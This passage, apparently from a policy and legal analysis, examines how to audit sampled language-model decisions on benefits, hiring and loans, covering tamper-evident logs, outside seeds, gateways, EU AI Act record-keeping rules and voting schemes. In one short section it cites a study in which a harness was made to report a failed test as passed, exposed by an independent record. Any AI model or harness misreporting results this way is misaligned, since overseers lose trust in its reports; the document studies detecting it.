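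*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies that each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that one certificate is among a million, the log supplies about 20 hashes, from which anyone can recompute the root. A similar proof of at most 21 hashes shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

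A dishonest log operator can still show different versions of the log to different people, as Laurie and colleagues acknowledge. One remedy is for users to pass on the signed roots they receive, which lets a monitor detect conflicting versions, according to the formal analysis in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026).

Another remedy is a group of witnesses. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness signs a log's new root only if it is consistent with the roots the witness signed before. The network it describes has 15 devices with custodians around the world. If users accept a root only when eight of the 15 witnesses have signed it, any two accepted roots have at least one signer in common, so two conflicting versions of the log can both be accepted only if at least one witness breaks the rules. Witnesses do not check the entries,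 so they would also sign a log from which the agency had omitted three draws.

Certificate authorities submit their certificates because many browsers refuse those without proof of logging. Someone also has to watch the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for an internet address belonging to the company Cloudflare. They were in the public logs, but Cloudflare reports in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it learned of them only in September 2025. Its own monitoring service had failed to raise an alert. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky, because most programs that use this address do not require logged certificates.

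A benefits law could similarly give a decision no effect unless it appeared in a public log, but the agency would then only have to log the draw it kept. A criminal can't use a false certificate unless a browser accepts it, whereas an official can discard a draw without anyone accepting it. The agency therefore has to register each run before anyone knows its result.

### Numbering and limiting the runs

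German cash registers record each transaction from the moment it starts. An ordinance published by Germany's justice ministry requires a security module to give each transaction a start time, a consecutive number, and a time of completion or cancellation. The numbers must make missing records recognisable, so a cashier who starts a sale and then deletes it leaves a gap in the sequence. An amendment in a German parliamentary paper adds a signature counter and extends the rules to taximeter apps.

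An outside registry could issue a run number when the agency commits to the benefits file. If the registry issued number 4,117 on Monday and the agency has no result for it on Friday, the auditor knows which run to ask about. But this check would miss any run an official made without requesting a number.

A gateway can prevent unrecorded runs on the agency's own account. It is a server operated by someone outside the benefits office, and only it has the password to the provider's service. The gateway checks that the registry has accepted the case, forwards the request once, stores the answer and rejects any second request for the same case.

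Dai and colleagues built a comparable arrangement for 84 runs of AI agents. Each agent could reach the outside only through a logging server, and every attempt to connect by another route failed. A gateway needs the same kind of network restriction, or an official can bypass it.

### Comparing the agency's log with the provider's records

The provider of a commercial model charges for runs, so it keeps usage and billing records that the agency did not write. Zhao recommends reconciling separate records of this kind in both directions. A run found only in the provider's records may be a hidden draw, and one found only in the agency's log may be invented.

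Dai and colleagues tested two-way comparison on AI agents, using a separate record of all messages between harness and model. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They also retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls from these runs, and every copy matched the separate record byte for byte.

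Monthly bills are much weaker evidence. Suppose the agency makes 6,000 runs a month, with an average length of 2,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 500. If its log omits the length of each run, the auditor can only compare the bill with an expected total of 12 million tokens. The actual total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 39,000 tokens, or 19 average runs, so the auditor would not notice a dozen hidden runs. If the log contains each run's exact token count, its total should match the bill, and even one hidden run would create a discrepancy. Matching each request by its identifier is better because it also shows which run is missing.

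An extra run in the provider's records does not show who made it or why. In a constructed example from Zhao, an AI agent's log contains three emails, but the mail server recorded four. Because a person may have used the same account, the auditor cannot tell who sent the fourth. The agency should therefore reserve one account for decisions and use separate accounts for testing and staff training.

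This comparison requires a provider that is independent of the agency. If the agency runs the model on its own machines, it writes both sets of records, and only an outside gateway can supply a second account. Even records from separate sources can match and both be false. Dai and colleagues made a harness report a failed software test as passed to both the model and the log, so the messages matched. A separate record of the test program's exit code showed that the test had failed. Similarly, if an official alters an applicant's income before sending the file, the agency's and provider's records will match, and the auditor will need the applicant's own copy to find the change.

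### Retries that do not give a second chance

Operators sometimes have legitimate reasons to repeat a run, such as a failed connection or unusable output. Drug laboratories have similar problems with interrupted tests. Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance in Response to Continued Lapses* (2018) explains that the US drug regulator, the FDA, expects laboratories to record, investigate and justify aborted runs of chromatography, a technique for measuring what a sample contains. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) lists misconduct identified in FDA warning letters, including discarding results and "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until the product passes.

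If the connection fails after the provider has finished the run, the gateway should request the stored answer instead of a new one. If the run itself stopped, the agency repeats it with the same seed. Officials should not see partial output, because someone who sees that the reasoning is leading to a refusal has a motive to report a fault. Lim and Yong add that a service can link each retry to the original request and record missed deadlines.

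Malformed output is harder to deal with, because the same seed will usually produce the same defect. As noted earlier, repeating such runs with new seeds can favour one answer. Suppose the output is malformed in 20 percent of refusals but only 5 percent of approvals, and the program redraws until the format is right. For the benefits file, with an approval probability of p = 0.30, the chance of approval becomes

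(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34

The agency can avoid much of this by having a registered program repair the format without another draw, for example by reading "refused" as "refuse". If the repair fails, the rules could allow one more draw and then send the file to a named caseworker. The program, not an official, should decide whether the output is defective. The new seed should come from a later beacon round, so that nobody can compare the two answers before rejecting the first.

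The auditor can also check whether reported faults were genuine by using the recorded seeds to complete the interrupted runs and see what each would have decided. If ten applicants with p = 0.30 each received a new draw after a genuine fault, the chance that all ten interrupted runs would have ended in refusal is about 1 in 35.

Caseworkers who use an ordinary chat window need a different kind of record, because they may be able to regenerate an answer or delete a conversation. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each regenerated answer as a new branch and keeps cryptographic evidence of deleted conversations. The user and the server both sign the state of the whole account, so neither can later replace it without detection. An auditor could then count the branches for a disputed case.

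### Private rehearsal

An official with a copy of the model can run the file at home. These runs will leave no trace in the provider's bill, the gateway or the registry, and no logging rule can change that. The seed determines what the official can gain from such a rehearsal.

Someone who can choose or predict the seed can steer the result in the ways described earlier. If the seed depends on a beacon value that does not yet exist, he can still run 100 rehearsals and might get 30 approvals and 70 refusals. He then knows that the probability of approval, p, is about 0.30, but the official draw still has about a 70 percent chance of refusal.

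A dishonest official can still benefit from knowing p. In the earlier example, one wording of the instructions gave the applicant a 30 percent chance and another gave 70 percent. The official could try both beforehand and register whichever suited him, without knowing the seed. Freezing the instructions before any cases arrive prevents this, as long as the model reads the applicant's own documents and not a summary that an official can reword. If some files go to the model and others to a caseworker, a fixed rule should decide which. Otherwise the official could learn that a friend's chances with the model are poor and send the friend's file to a sympathetic colleague.

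Greedy decoding makes rehearsal more powerful because it involves no random choice that could be kept secret from the official. By running each wording once in private, the official can learn exactly what the agency's system will decide, apart from rounding differences.

### Privacy and storage

A complete record of a benefits decision may contain the applicant's income, illnesses and family circumstances, so it cannot go into a public log. The agency can publish a commitment to each record and keep the record encrypted. The public entry should use a random identifier, because a name would reveal that the person had applied for the benefit. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording indiscriminately raises privacy and surveillance concerns, and that too much information can make a process harder to understand.

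An agency can delete personal data without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and outcomes, and logs the erasure. An auditor can then still count the entries but can no longer replay those decisions. The agency should therefore keep the contents at least until the appeal deadline has passed, subject to any legal retention period.

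The text takes up little space. A record of 5,000 tokens is about 20 kilobytes, so 300 cases a day would need about 1.5 gigabytes in a working year. In Xing and colleagues' prototype, the security data added 0.9 percent to 21 kilobytes of text. Dai and colleagues' separate record needed at least 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked, but took 2.78 times in practice because some harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. Cryptographic proofs are much larger. Those in Solberg's system are 135 megabytes each and would add about 40 gigabytes a day for the same 300 cases.

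### What a missing record means

Zhao recommends three possible verdicts on a claim such as "the agency drew once on every file". The claim is contradicted if the auditor finds even one authenticated extra draw. It is supported if the evidence would have revealed any extra draw but shows none. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the record that would have settled it.

A lost log does not prove manipulation. Suppose officials steer one file in 10,000 and delete the record in half of those cases, while the other files lose their records one time in 1,000. A missing record then multiplies the odds of manipulation by 500, but the probability is still only about 5 percent. If a storage failure erased every record from one hour, the loss is even weaker evidence about any one file. Missing records on only one official's files are much more suspicious. Zhao would have the auditor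 report any loss as a separate failure of record-keeping.

A court may still hold the agency responsible for evidence that it had a duty to keep. Kroll and colleagues, for example, propose that a court presume the worst when an agency cannot open a commitment. This rule gives the agency a reason to keep its records without requiring the court to find that anyone cheated.

The rule for handling lost records must not give officials a reason to delete them. If the agency redraws every case whose record is missing, an official who dislikes an answer can delete the record to get another draw. Depositing the secret key with a court, as suggested earlier for withheld results, also prevents these second chances if the court holds the encrypted case file too. The court can then repeat the original draw, so deleting the record does not change the answer.

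## What do laws and standards require, and is it enough?

The EU AI Act will require logs for many AI decisions about people, but its logging articles do not mention seeds, sampling settings or repeated runs. An operator could comply with them and still run the system four times on the same case and keep the result it prefers. If operators also had to record the seed, an auditor could replay the decision, but an operator could still try different seeds until one gave the result it wanted. To prevent both practices, a rule has to require a seed from a source the operator does not control and allow only one recorded run per case.

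### Logs under the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so it would normally cover the benefits agency's model. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act places some duties on the operator, which it calls the "deployer", and others on the supplier, which it calls the "provider". The supplier is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Another company may run the model's computation. An agency that builds its own system is both supplier and operator.

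Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and helping the operator monitor its use. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE, these contents include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match, and the people who verified the results.

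The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, so the supplier has to work out what to log for a benefits decision. One supplier could reasonably log a second run on the same person's file as a sign of risk to that person's rights, while another could treat it as routine. The European Commission has to write guidelines on applying Article 12 and could use them to settle the question without a change to the law.

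Article 19 requires the supplier to keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the operator (*Record-Keeping*, compliance documentation from the company BAUER GROUP). The supplier must keep logs longer if the system's purpose requires it. But an agency that kept logs for only six months could delete the record of a January refusal in July, before a court had heard the appeal.

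Six months is also short compared with the time regulators have to act. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a recent amendment that lets the Commission's AI Office impose fines up to five years after an infringement. The AI Office can order a company to retain documents, but the order can't restore a log the company has already deleted. The AI Office also supervises only certain systems, mainly those whose supplier developed the underlying general-purpose model too, and national authorities would usually supervise the benefits agency.

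A second gap is in the independent records that an auditor needs to find hidden runs. Suppose a software company sells the agency its benefits system and sends each case to a model run by a third company. Articles 19 and 26(6) cover the software company and the agency, but they do not require the third company to keep the usage records that would reveal three extra draws. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access that the software company needs to comply. The software company could use this agreement to secure the usage records, but it would have to think of asking for them.

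### The right to an explanation

The refused applicant has a separate right to an explanation under Article 86 (reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). It applies to most Annex III systems when a decision based on one has legal or similarly significant effects and, in the applicant's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

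An applicant could argue that a 30 percent chance of the opposite result is part of the AI system's role, but this is not stated in the article, and most agencies have probably never estimated that chance. In a typical explanation, the agency would instead repeat the model's reasons for refusing. Those reasons may be sound even if another draw would have led to approval for equally sound reasons, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found when a legal expert compared contradictory answers. Such an explanation helps the applicant dispute the merits but does not show how many times the agency ran the model.

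### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before those for Annex III systems were due to start. According to its recitals, late standards and the slow creation of national oversight bodies had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained more time.

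The postponement covers Articles 12, 19 and 26. The start date for a given system now depends on its use and age.

| System | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New system for an Annex III use, such as benefits or hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| New system in an Annex I product | August 2, 2028 |
| Older system whose design changes significantly after the relevant date above | The change |
| Older system for public authorities, without such a change | August 2, 2030 |
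| Other older system, without such a change | No date |

A benefits agency that installs its system in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply, while a private lender that does the same might never have to. Few language-model systems are likely to stay unchanged for long, because model companies retire old versions within months or years. But the lender could argue that replacing one version with the next is not a significant change in design.

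The status of Article 86 is less clear. The postponement does not mention it, and the European Commission's *Article 86*, based on the law as of July 27, 2026, still includes the right to an explanation, so the right may have taken effect on the Act's general start date, August 2, 2026. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The provision on older systems also exempts them from the Act until they are significantly changed, except for its bans on certain practices and the 2030 deadline for public authorities. An agency could cite either of these limits to refuse an explanation today, and a court would have to decide.

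### What the draft standards say

Technical standards will fill in much of what Article 12 leaves open. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it matches the law, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A supplier who follows a listed standard is then presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. Two standards on logging are in preparation, one international and one European. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European standard builds on the technical foundation of the international one and links it to the AI Act.

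The November 2025 draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log. The technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria, so an auditor could ask a supplier why it had left out repeated runs. The draft's definitions and general requirements do not mention seeds, sampling settings or repeated runs. In VDE's summary of the information to log, retry attempts appear only as part of error handling, which does not cover an official who reruns a file because he dislikes the answer.

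The draft's list of triggers for logging includes user requests and their outcomes. A supplier that logged every request would record a rerun made through the system, but not one made on a private copy. Anyone who builds a system that samples its answers can foresee that someone may run it twice. The draft's introduction says that developers cannot fully know what to log until a system is running, which is a fair point about unexpected faults but not about reruns.

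The May 2026 draft of the European standard prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability for Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and operated within its intended purpose. An agency that drew four times on the refused file would pass this test, because each draw used the right version for the right purpose. The definition addresses only the first of the auditor's four questions, about the model and its settings. The draft's definitions and opening principles do not mention seeds or repeated draws.

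Other parts of the draft could help an auditor. It defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, and its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which could cover a run that started but never returned an answer. If a possible harm is irreversible, the supplier must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm. This longer period might apply to a family that loses its home after a wrongful refusal. However, completeness can be judged only against a list of events, which the supplier writes.

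Neither standard was final in mid-2026. Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed both as under development in July. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, already gives ISO/IEC 24970 a 2026 date. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry from the Serbian standards body ISS, gave July 27 as the end date for the public enquiry on prEN 18229-1.

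In *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced measures to have the AI Act standards available by the end of 2026. But the catalogue entries for the two drafts now give publication dates of May 30, 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and June 14, 2027 for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. Suppliers would have about six months before the Annex III duties start. A supplier could probably follow both standards without recording seeds or discarded draws, unless the final texts explicitly require these records.

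Even a detailed log may leave out how people used the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) says that current logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors. It argues that this is not enough for decisions that people and AI make together, because many failures come from how people delegate to the system and oversee it. For example, when the caseworker reruns only the answers that surprise her, such a log might contain both runs, but it would not show why one applicant got a second run and another did not.

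*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a community post on the Commission's Futurium platform, argues that a record matters only when an outsider tries to use it, and that the outsider must then be able to trust it without trusting the operator. Article 12 requires automatic recording but does not require an outside party to hold a copy.

### Stricter rules for medicines and hiring

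Some regulators have considered keeping random outputs out of important decisions. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 to the EU's guide on good manufacturing practice for medicines. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use a model in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, if it may give different outputs for identical inputs. The draft also excludes generative AI from these applications. The exclusion may be dropped, because the European Medicines Agency has been reconsidering the draft in 2026.

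Such a ban would end selective rerunning of identical requests, but not the private rewording described earlier.

California's Civil Rights Council employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The definition covers data that results from using such a system, so it appears to include the output of a discarded run. Four years is also far more useful for an appeal than six months. But the employer keeps the data, so an auditor still needs a second record to discover that a run is missing.

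### Four possible rules

A legislator who wanted to close these gaps could choose among four rules of increasing strictness:

1. **Output log.** The operator records the input and output of each decision.
2. **Log with seed.** The operator also records the model version, the settings and the seed.
3. **Fixed seed.** The operator chooses one seed in advance, registers it and uses it for every case.
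4. **Outside seed.** The operator registers the complete file and the settings, takes the seed from a value that nobody involved controls, and draws once. An outside registry enforces the limit of one draw per case.

The table shows what each rule does about the main ways to steer a decision. "Detectable" means an auditor can find the manipulation by replaying the decision or checking it token by token, as long as the model is still available.

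| Manipulation | Output log | Log with seed | Fixed seed | Outside seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record an answer the model did not give | Hard to detect | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| Use another model or other settings | Hard to detect | Mostly detectable | Mostly detectable | Mostly detectable |
| Rerun and keep the preferred answer | Possible | Possible | Pointless | Prevented |
| Search for a favourable seed | Possible | Possible | Possible before registration | Prevented |
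| Reword the request privately until the answer changes | Possible | Possible | Possible | Of little use |

With an outside seed, private rewording can still show an official which wording is more generous, but it cannot guarantee an answer.

### What a recorded seed adds

A duty to record the seed helps detect crude manipulation. If an official types "refuse" over the model's "approve", or secretly uses a much higher temperature, the recorded text will no longer match the output reproduced from the seed. An applicant could also ask an expert to repeat the decision, which is impossible with an output log alone.

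The duty does not stop an official from trying different seeds on a private copy of the system and entering the first one that leads to approval. The log then shows only that one run, and replaying it reproduces the approval.

Studying many recorded seeds would not help much either. In the single-token case, approved files with p = 0.30 will have values of u spread evenly between 0 and 0.30 whether or not the official searched for a favorable seed. The auditor can only compare the number of approvals with the number expected, which doesn't require seeds. A careless official might leave a trace by trying seeds 1, 2, 3 and so on. If seeds normally range over about 4.3 billion values, a randomly chosen seed would be below 100 about once in 43 million times. An official who tries random-looking seeds would not leave this trace.

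A duty to record seeds could even make steering easier. Some commercial services do not let customers set a seed, so to comply, their customers would have to switch to a service that does or run an open model themselves. Either option lets an official choose the seed. On a service that does not accept seeds, an official can still rerun the model, but each rerun goes through the provider, whose usage records can reveal it.

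An agency that uses such a service could therefore take the simpler approach of having an outside gateway forward one request per case and letting the provider pick the random numbers. This would prevent the agency's staff from rerunning cases or searching for seeds, at little expense. However, the agency could no longer replay decisions, and applicants would have to trust the provider not to favour anyone. That may be acceptable if the provider is a large company with no interest in individual benefits claims, but less so if it works closely with the agency.

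### How a fixed seed can hide a pass mark

Fixing the seed removes chance for a given file, so identical files get identical answers and rerunning a file doesn't change the result. But the operator still has to choose the seed, and this choice can affect every applicant.

Suppose the model answers with a single token and the program restarts its random number generator for each case. A fixed seed then gives the same random number u every time. If u = 0.62, the agency approves every file with an approval probability above 0.62 and refuses the rest, so the seed in effect sets an unannounced pass mark. The refused applicant, with p = 0.30, would lose every time.

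The agency could use this to change its overall approval rate. Suppose it has 1,000 files whose approval probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It would approve 380 of them with a seed that gives u = 0.62, and 890 with one that gives u = 0.11. If it tried 20 seeds and kept the strictest, it would approve about 48 files on average. It could then register that seed before the first case arrived and follow the rule from then on.

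With a reasoning model, the effect is much smaller, because the same random numbers lead to different choices in different texts. If the files behave roughly like independent draws, an honestly chosen seed approves about 500 of the 1,000 files, with a standard deviation of 13. An agency that tried 20 seeds and kept the strictest would approve about 476, so about 24 fewer people would still get benefits because of its choice. A legislator who wants a fixed seed should therefore have an outsider choose it, for example by naming a future beacon value before the agency can test any seeds.

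Combining the fixed seed with each case number would give every file different random numbers, which would remove the common pass mark. But two applicants with identical files could then get different answers by chance.

### Who can predict the answer?

A fixed seed makes results predictable, which can help or hurt applicants. Someone who resubmits an unchanged file will get the same answer, so applying repeatedly doesn't help. With a new seed each time, an applicant could keep applying until a draw led to approval.

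If the model, the instructions and the seed are public, people can also predict the answer to a changed file. An applicant can test different versions of a supporting letter at home. With a reasoning model, each version works almost like a new draw, so someone who tests up to five versions has an 83 percent chance of finding one that leads to approval. An applicant who cannot do this, or pay a consultant to do it, has a 30 percent chance of approval. The fixed seed would stop officials from rerunning the model, but applicants with enough resources could still do much the same thing.

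Keeping the seed secret protects against applicants but not against officials who know it or people they tell. The outside seed described earlier avoids both problems because it depends on a future beacon value and the agency's secret key.

### Cost and privacy

Recording the seed costs almost nothing, but keeping a decision replayable is more expensive because someone has to preserve the model, the software and a suitable machine for as long as an appeal is possible. If the law requires logs to be kept for at least six months but doesn't require keeping the model, an agency may have a complete log and still be unable to replay the decision.

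An outside seed adds the cost of a registry and a gateway. The random values are free, and a wait of about a minute hardly matters for a benefits decision, especially as many files can wait for the same value. Most of the expense is setup, so the cost per case would be high for a small employer and low for a national agency. Small operators could share a gateway. Having their software supplier run it would save money, but the supplier would then be checking its own customers.

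The ISO/IEC draft warns that logging can make a system slower and more complex, and asks organisations to weigh this against the need for oversight. It also requires them to identify their privacy and security requirements. The seed adds little to the privacy risk because it contains nothing about the applicant. The case file is the sensitive part, and an auditor needs it under any of the four rules.

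The law could tie the minimum retention period to the appeal deadline instead of setting the same six months for everything. Agencies could then delete records of uncontested decisions soon after that deadline and keep the rest until the case ended.

### Which rule for which decision?

The case for a strict rule depends mainly on how much a wrong answer would hurt someone, how easily it can be corrected, and whether anyone gains by influencing the result.

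An output log is enough for tasks such as sorting incoming mail or drafting letters that staff will rewrite, because nobody gains much from sampling a second output and people can correct a bad result when they see it.

A log that includes the random seed suits systems that advise a person who examines the whole file before deciding. In these systems, the log is mainly for finding out what went wrong after a mistake. It should include every run, not just the last, because otherwise a caseworker could show a supervisor only the advice she agreed with. If staff accept the model's advice almost every time, the advice is effectively the decision and needs a stricter rule.

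A fixed seed is useful for testing, such as comparing two versions of the instructions on the same files. For real decisions, it is reasonable only if an outsider picks it and applicants have little opportunity to tailor their files to it.

When a model's answer largely decides a benefit, a job application or a loan, it is justified to require a random seed from outside the organization and a single recorded draw. A wrongful refusal can do serious harm, and someone may want to interfere to help a friend, hurt a rival or save money. Applicants also rarely have another way to find out that the organization ran the model more than once.

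Using the outside seed for all files of the same kind is simpler than reserving it for close cases, and it adds little work per file. The seed matters less for a file with an approval probability of 0.999, which is hard to steer towards refusal. But the agency can find the close cases only by running the model several times on every file, and each run produces another answer that an official might prefer.

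## Should a decision rest on a single draw?

A single draw is hard to defend when everyone who qualifies is legally entitled to a benefit, because two applicants with identical files can get opposite answers. Taking several draws and letting a person decide the close cases is more consistent, but it costs more to run and audit. Chance is easier to justify when there are fewer places than deserving applicants, but the agency should then hold an open lottery instead of relying on a model's random sampling.

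### Always taking the most probable token

Greedy decoding removes the random choice with the least effort and is the easiest method to audit. Auditors have no seed to check, and anyone with the model can reproduce the answer exactly if the server's computations are repeatable. The draft Annex 22 on medicines favours this kind of repeatability.

When the answer is a single token, greedy decoding approves every file with an approval probability (p) above 0.50 and refuses every file below it. Files with p = 0.49 and p = 0.01 therefore get identical refusals. Of 1,000 applicants with p = 0.49, single draws would approve about 490, while greedy decoding would approve none.

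With a reasoning model, greedy decoding may give the less probable verdict. Suppose the model can start its reasoning with one of four tokens, which have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and only the first leads to approval. Sampling would approve the file 30% of the time, but greedy decoding approves it every time because it always picks the most probable token.

The result also depends heavily on the wording. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tested a model that sorted cases into categories at temperature 0. The paper measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For one set of categories, two identical reruns gave kappas of 0.95 and 0.91. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning gave 0.68, and replacing the category names with neutral codes while keeping the same definitions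 gave 0.57.

The applicant's wording can matter too. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite consumers' complaints about financial firms in 36 writing styles and told them to keep every fact. Three AI systems, one running at temperature 0, then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time.

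An official who wants a particular answer from a model is unlikely to run out of ways to word the question. *Not ready for the bench* reports that an earlier study by Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and found the models' answers unreliable.

### Taking a majority of several draws

An agency can keep the sampling and follow the majority of n draws. If n is odd, the chance of approval is

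Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

The table compares this with a single draw and with greedy decoding of a one-token answer.

| Approval probability | 1 draw | 5 draws | 25 draws | 101 draws | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 16% | 2% | nearly 0% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 45% | 41% | 31% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.49 | 49% | 48% | 46% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 84% | 98% | nearly 100% | 100% |

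Voting makes the benefits file's result stable but hardly helps a file near 0.50. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *BARS* that, with two possible answers, the number of draws needed to identify the majority reliably grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the gap between their probabilities. The benefits file has a gap of 0.40, and about 15 draws give the more probable answer a 95 percent chance of winning. A file with p = 0.49 has a gap of 0.02 and needs about 6,800 draws for the same chance.

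A stable answer can still be wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of draws grows, a wrong answer that is more probable than the right one becomes almost certain to outvote it. Suppose the agency has many files on which the model gives its preferred answer in 70 percent of draws, and that this answer is right for 80 percent of the files. Taking the majority of 25 draws instead of a single draw lowers the overall error rate from 38 percent to 21 percent. But for applicants whose files the model misjudges, it raises the error rate from 70 percent to 98 percent, so applying again will rarely help them. They need an appeal to someone who looks at the file afresh.

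The agency has to fix the number of draws and the rule for ties before it sees any answers. With four draws, the benefits file has a 26 percent chance of a two-two tie. Its overall chance of approval is 35 percent if a tie means approval and 8 percent if a tie means refusal. Feng and colleagues found that tie rules can also distort research results. They collected four verdicts on each pair of answers and measured how a lower temperature affected one model's accuracy. Settling ties with a coin flip, instead of counting them as no decision, changed the measured effect by 9.84 percentage points.

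An auditor can check a vote with the same tools as for a single draw, but has more to check. The agency can compute a separate seed for each draw from the case number, the beacon value and the draw's position in the series, and the gateway can allow exactly n requests. To save computation, the agency can stop a five-draw vote as soon as three draws agree, because the remaining draws can't change the result. The benefits file would then need 3.9 draws on average.

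Voting also gives an official more to gain from choosing the wording. In the earlier example, a second wording raised the approval probability from 0.30 to 0.70. An official who found that wording in private rehearsals would have a 70 percent chance of approval with one draw and a 98 percent chance with a vote of 25 draws. An agency that uses voting therefore has even more reason to freeze its instructions before any cases arrive.

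Spreading the votes over several wordings may not help much. When Priest had a model rewrite each complaint in three standard styles and averaged the outcomes, disagreement between decisions about money fell by less than one percentage point.

### Sending close cases to a person

When the vote is divided, the agency can report the split and let a caseworker decide. Liu and colleagues propose a similar method, which keeps sampling until one answer is clearly ahead and can decline to answer if the number of draws allowed looks too small to settle the question. On a set of school mathematics problems, it used 22.3 percent fewer draws than a fixed eight per question but declined 18.8 percent of the questions. If an agency with 300 cases a day had a similar share of unclear files, its caseworkers would have to decide about 56 cases a day.

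Chance still affects who gets a human decision. Suppose the agency draws ten times for each file and sends every file with three to seven approvals to a caseworker. A file with p = 0.30 then goes to a caseworker 62 percent of the time, and the agency refuses it automatically almost all the rest of the time. Referral could also treat groups unequally. Priest cites research in which declining to decide uncertain cases widened the gaps between groups, but found no such effect in the complaints study.

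For an auditor, referral moves the problem from the model to the caseworker, whose judgment nobody can replay. The record should show the split, the caseworker's name and the reasons. The agency also needs a fixed rule for assigning files to caseworkers. If a beacon value assigns files at random, the outcome again depends on chance whenever caseworkers would decide a file differently. *Randomization in Adjudication* (Samaha, 2009) makes this point about US courts, which assign cases to judges by lot hundreds of thousands of times a year. Because judges differ in competence and ideology, some litigants win or lose because of which judge they happen to get.

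A caseworker can do things that another draw cannot, such as phoning the applicant or asking for a missing document. Referring a case to a caseworker is most useful when the model's answers vary between draws because the file is incomplete.

### The argument for a lottery

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness often requires random allocation when there is not enough of a resource for everyone who deserves it. The alternatives discussed so far treat chance as a defect.

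Their first premise comes from the philosopher John Broome. A person has a claim to a good when fairness gives a reason for her to receive it, such as need or merit. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a rule that simply picks one of them overrides the other's claim, while an equal chance respects both. Broome adds that a slightly weaker claim should only somewhat reduce a person's chance. If one patient would survive with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.49, a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim would give the second a somewhat smaller chance of getting the kidney.

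The second premise is that nobody can measure claims exactly. The data may be poor, and equally accurate models may rank the same person differently. A rule that always picks the highest scores treats these estimates as certain, and it keeps making the same mistakes about the same people.

Those mistakes affect more decisions when many organisations use similar systems. Jain and colleagues note that more than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor for hiring tools. Suppose ten employers run the same model on an applicant with p = 0.30. With greedy decoding and a one-token answer, all ten refuse her. With independent draws, the chance that all ten refuse her is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. Independent draws don't create more jobs, but they make it less likely that the same people are refused everywhere.

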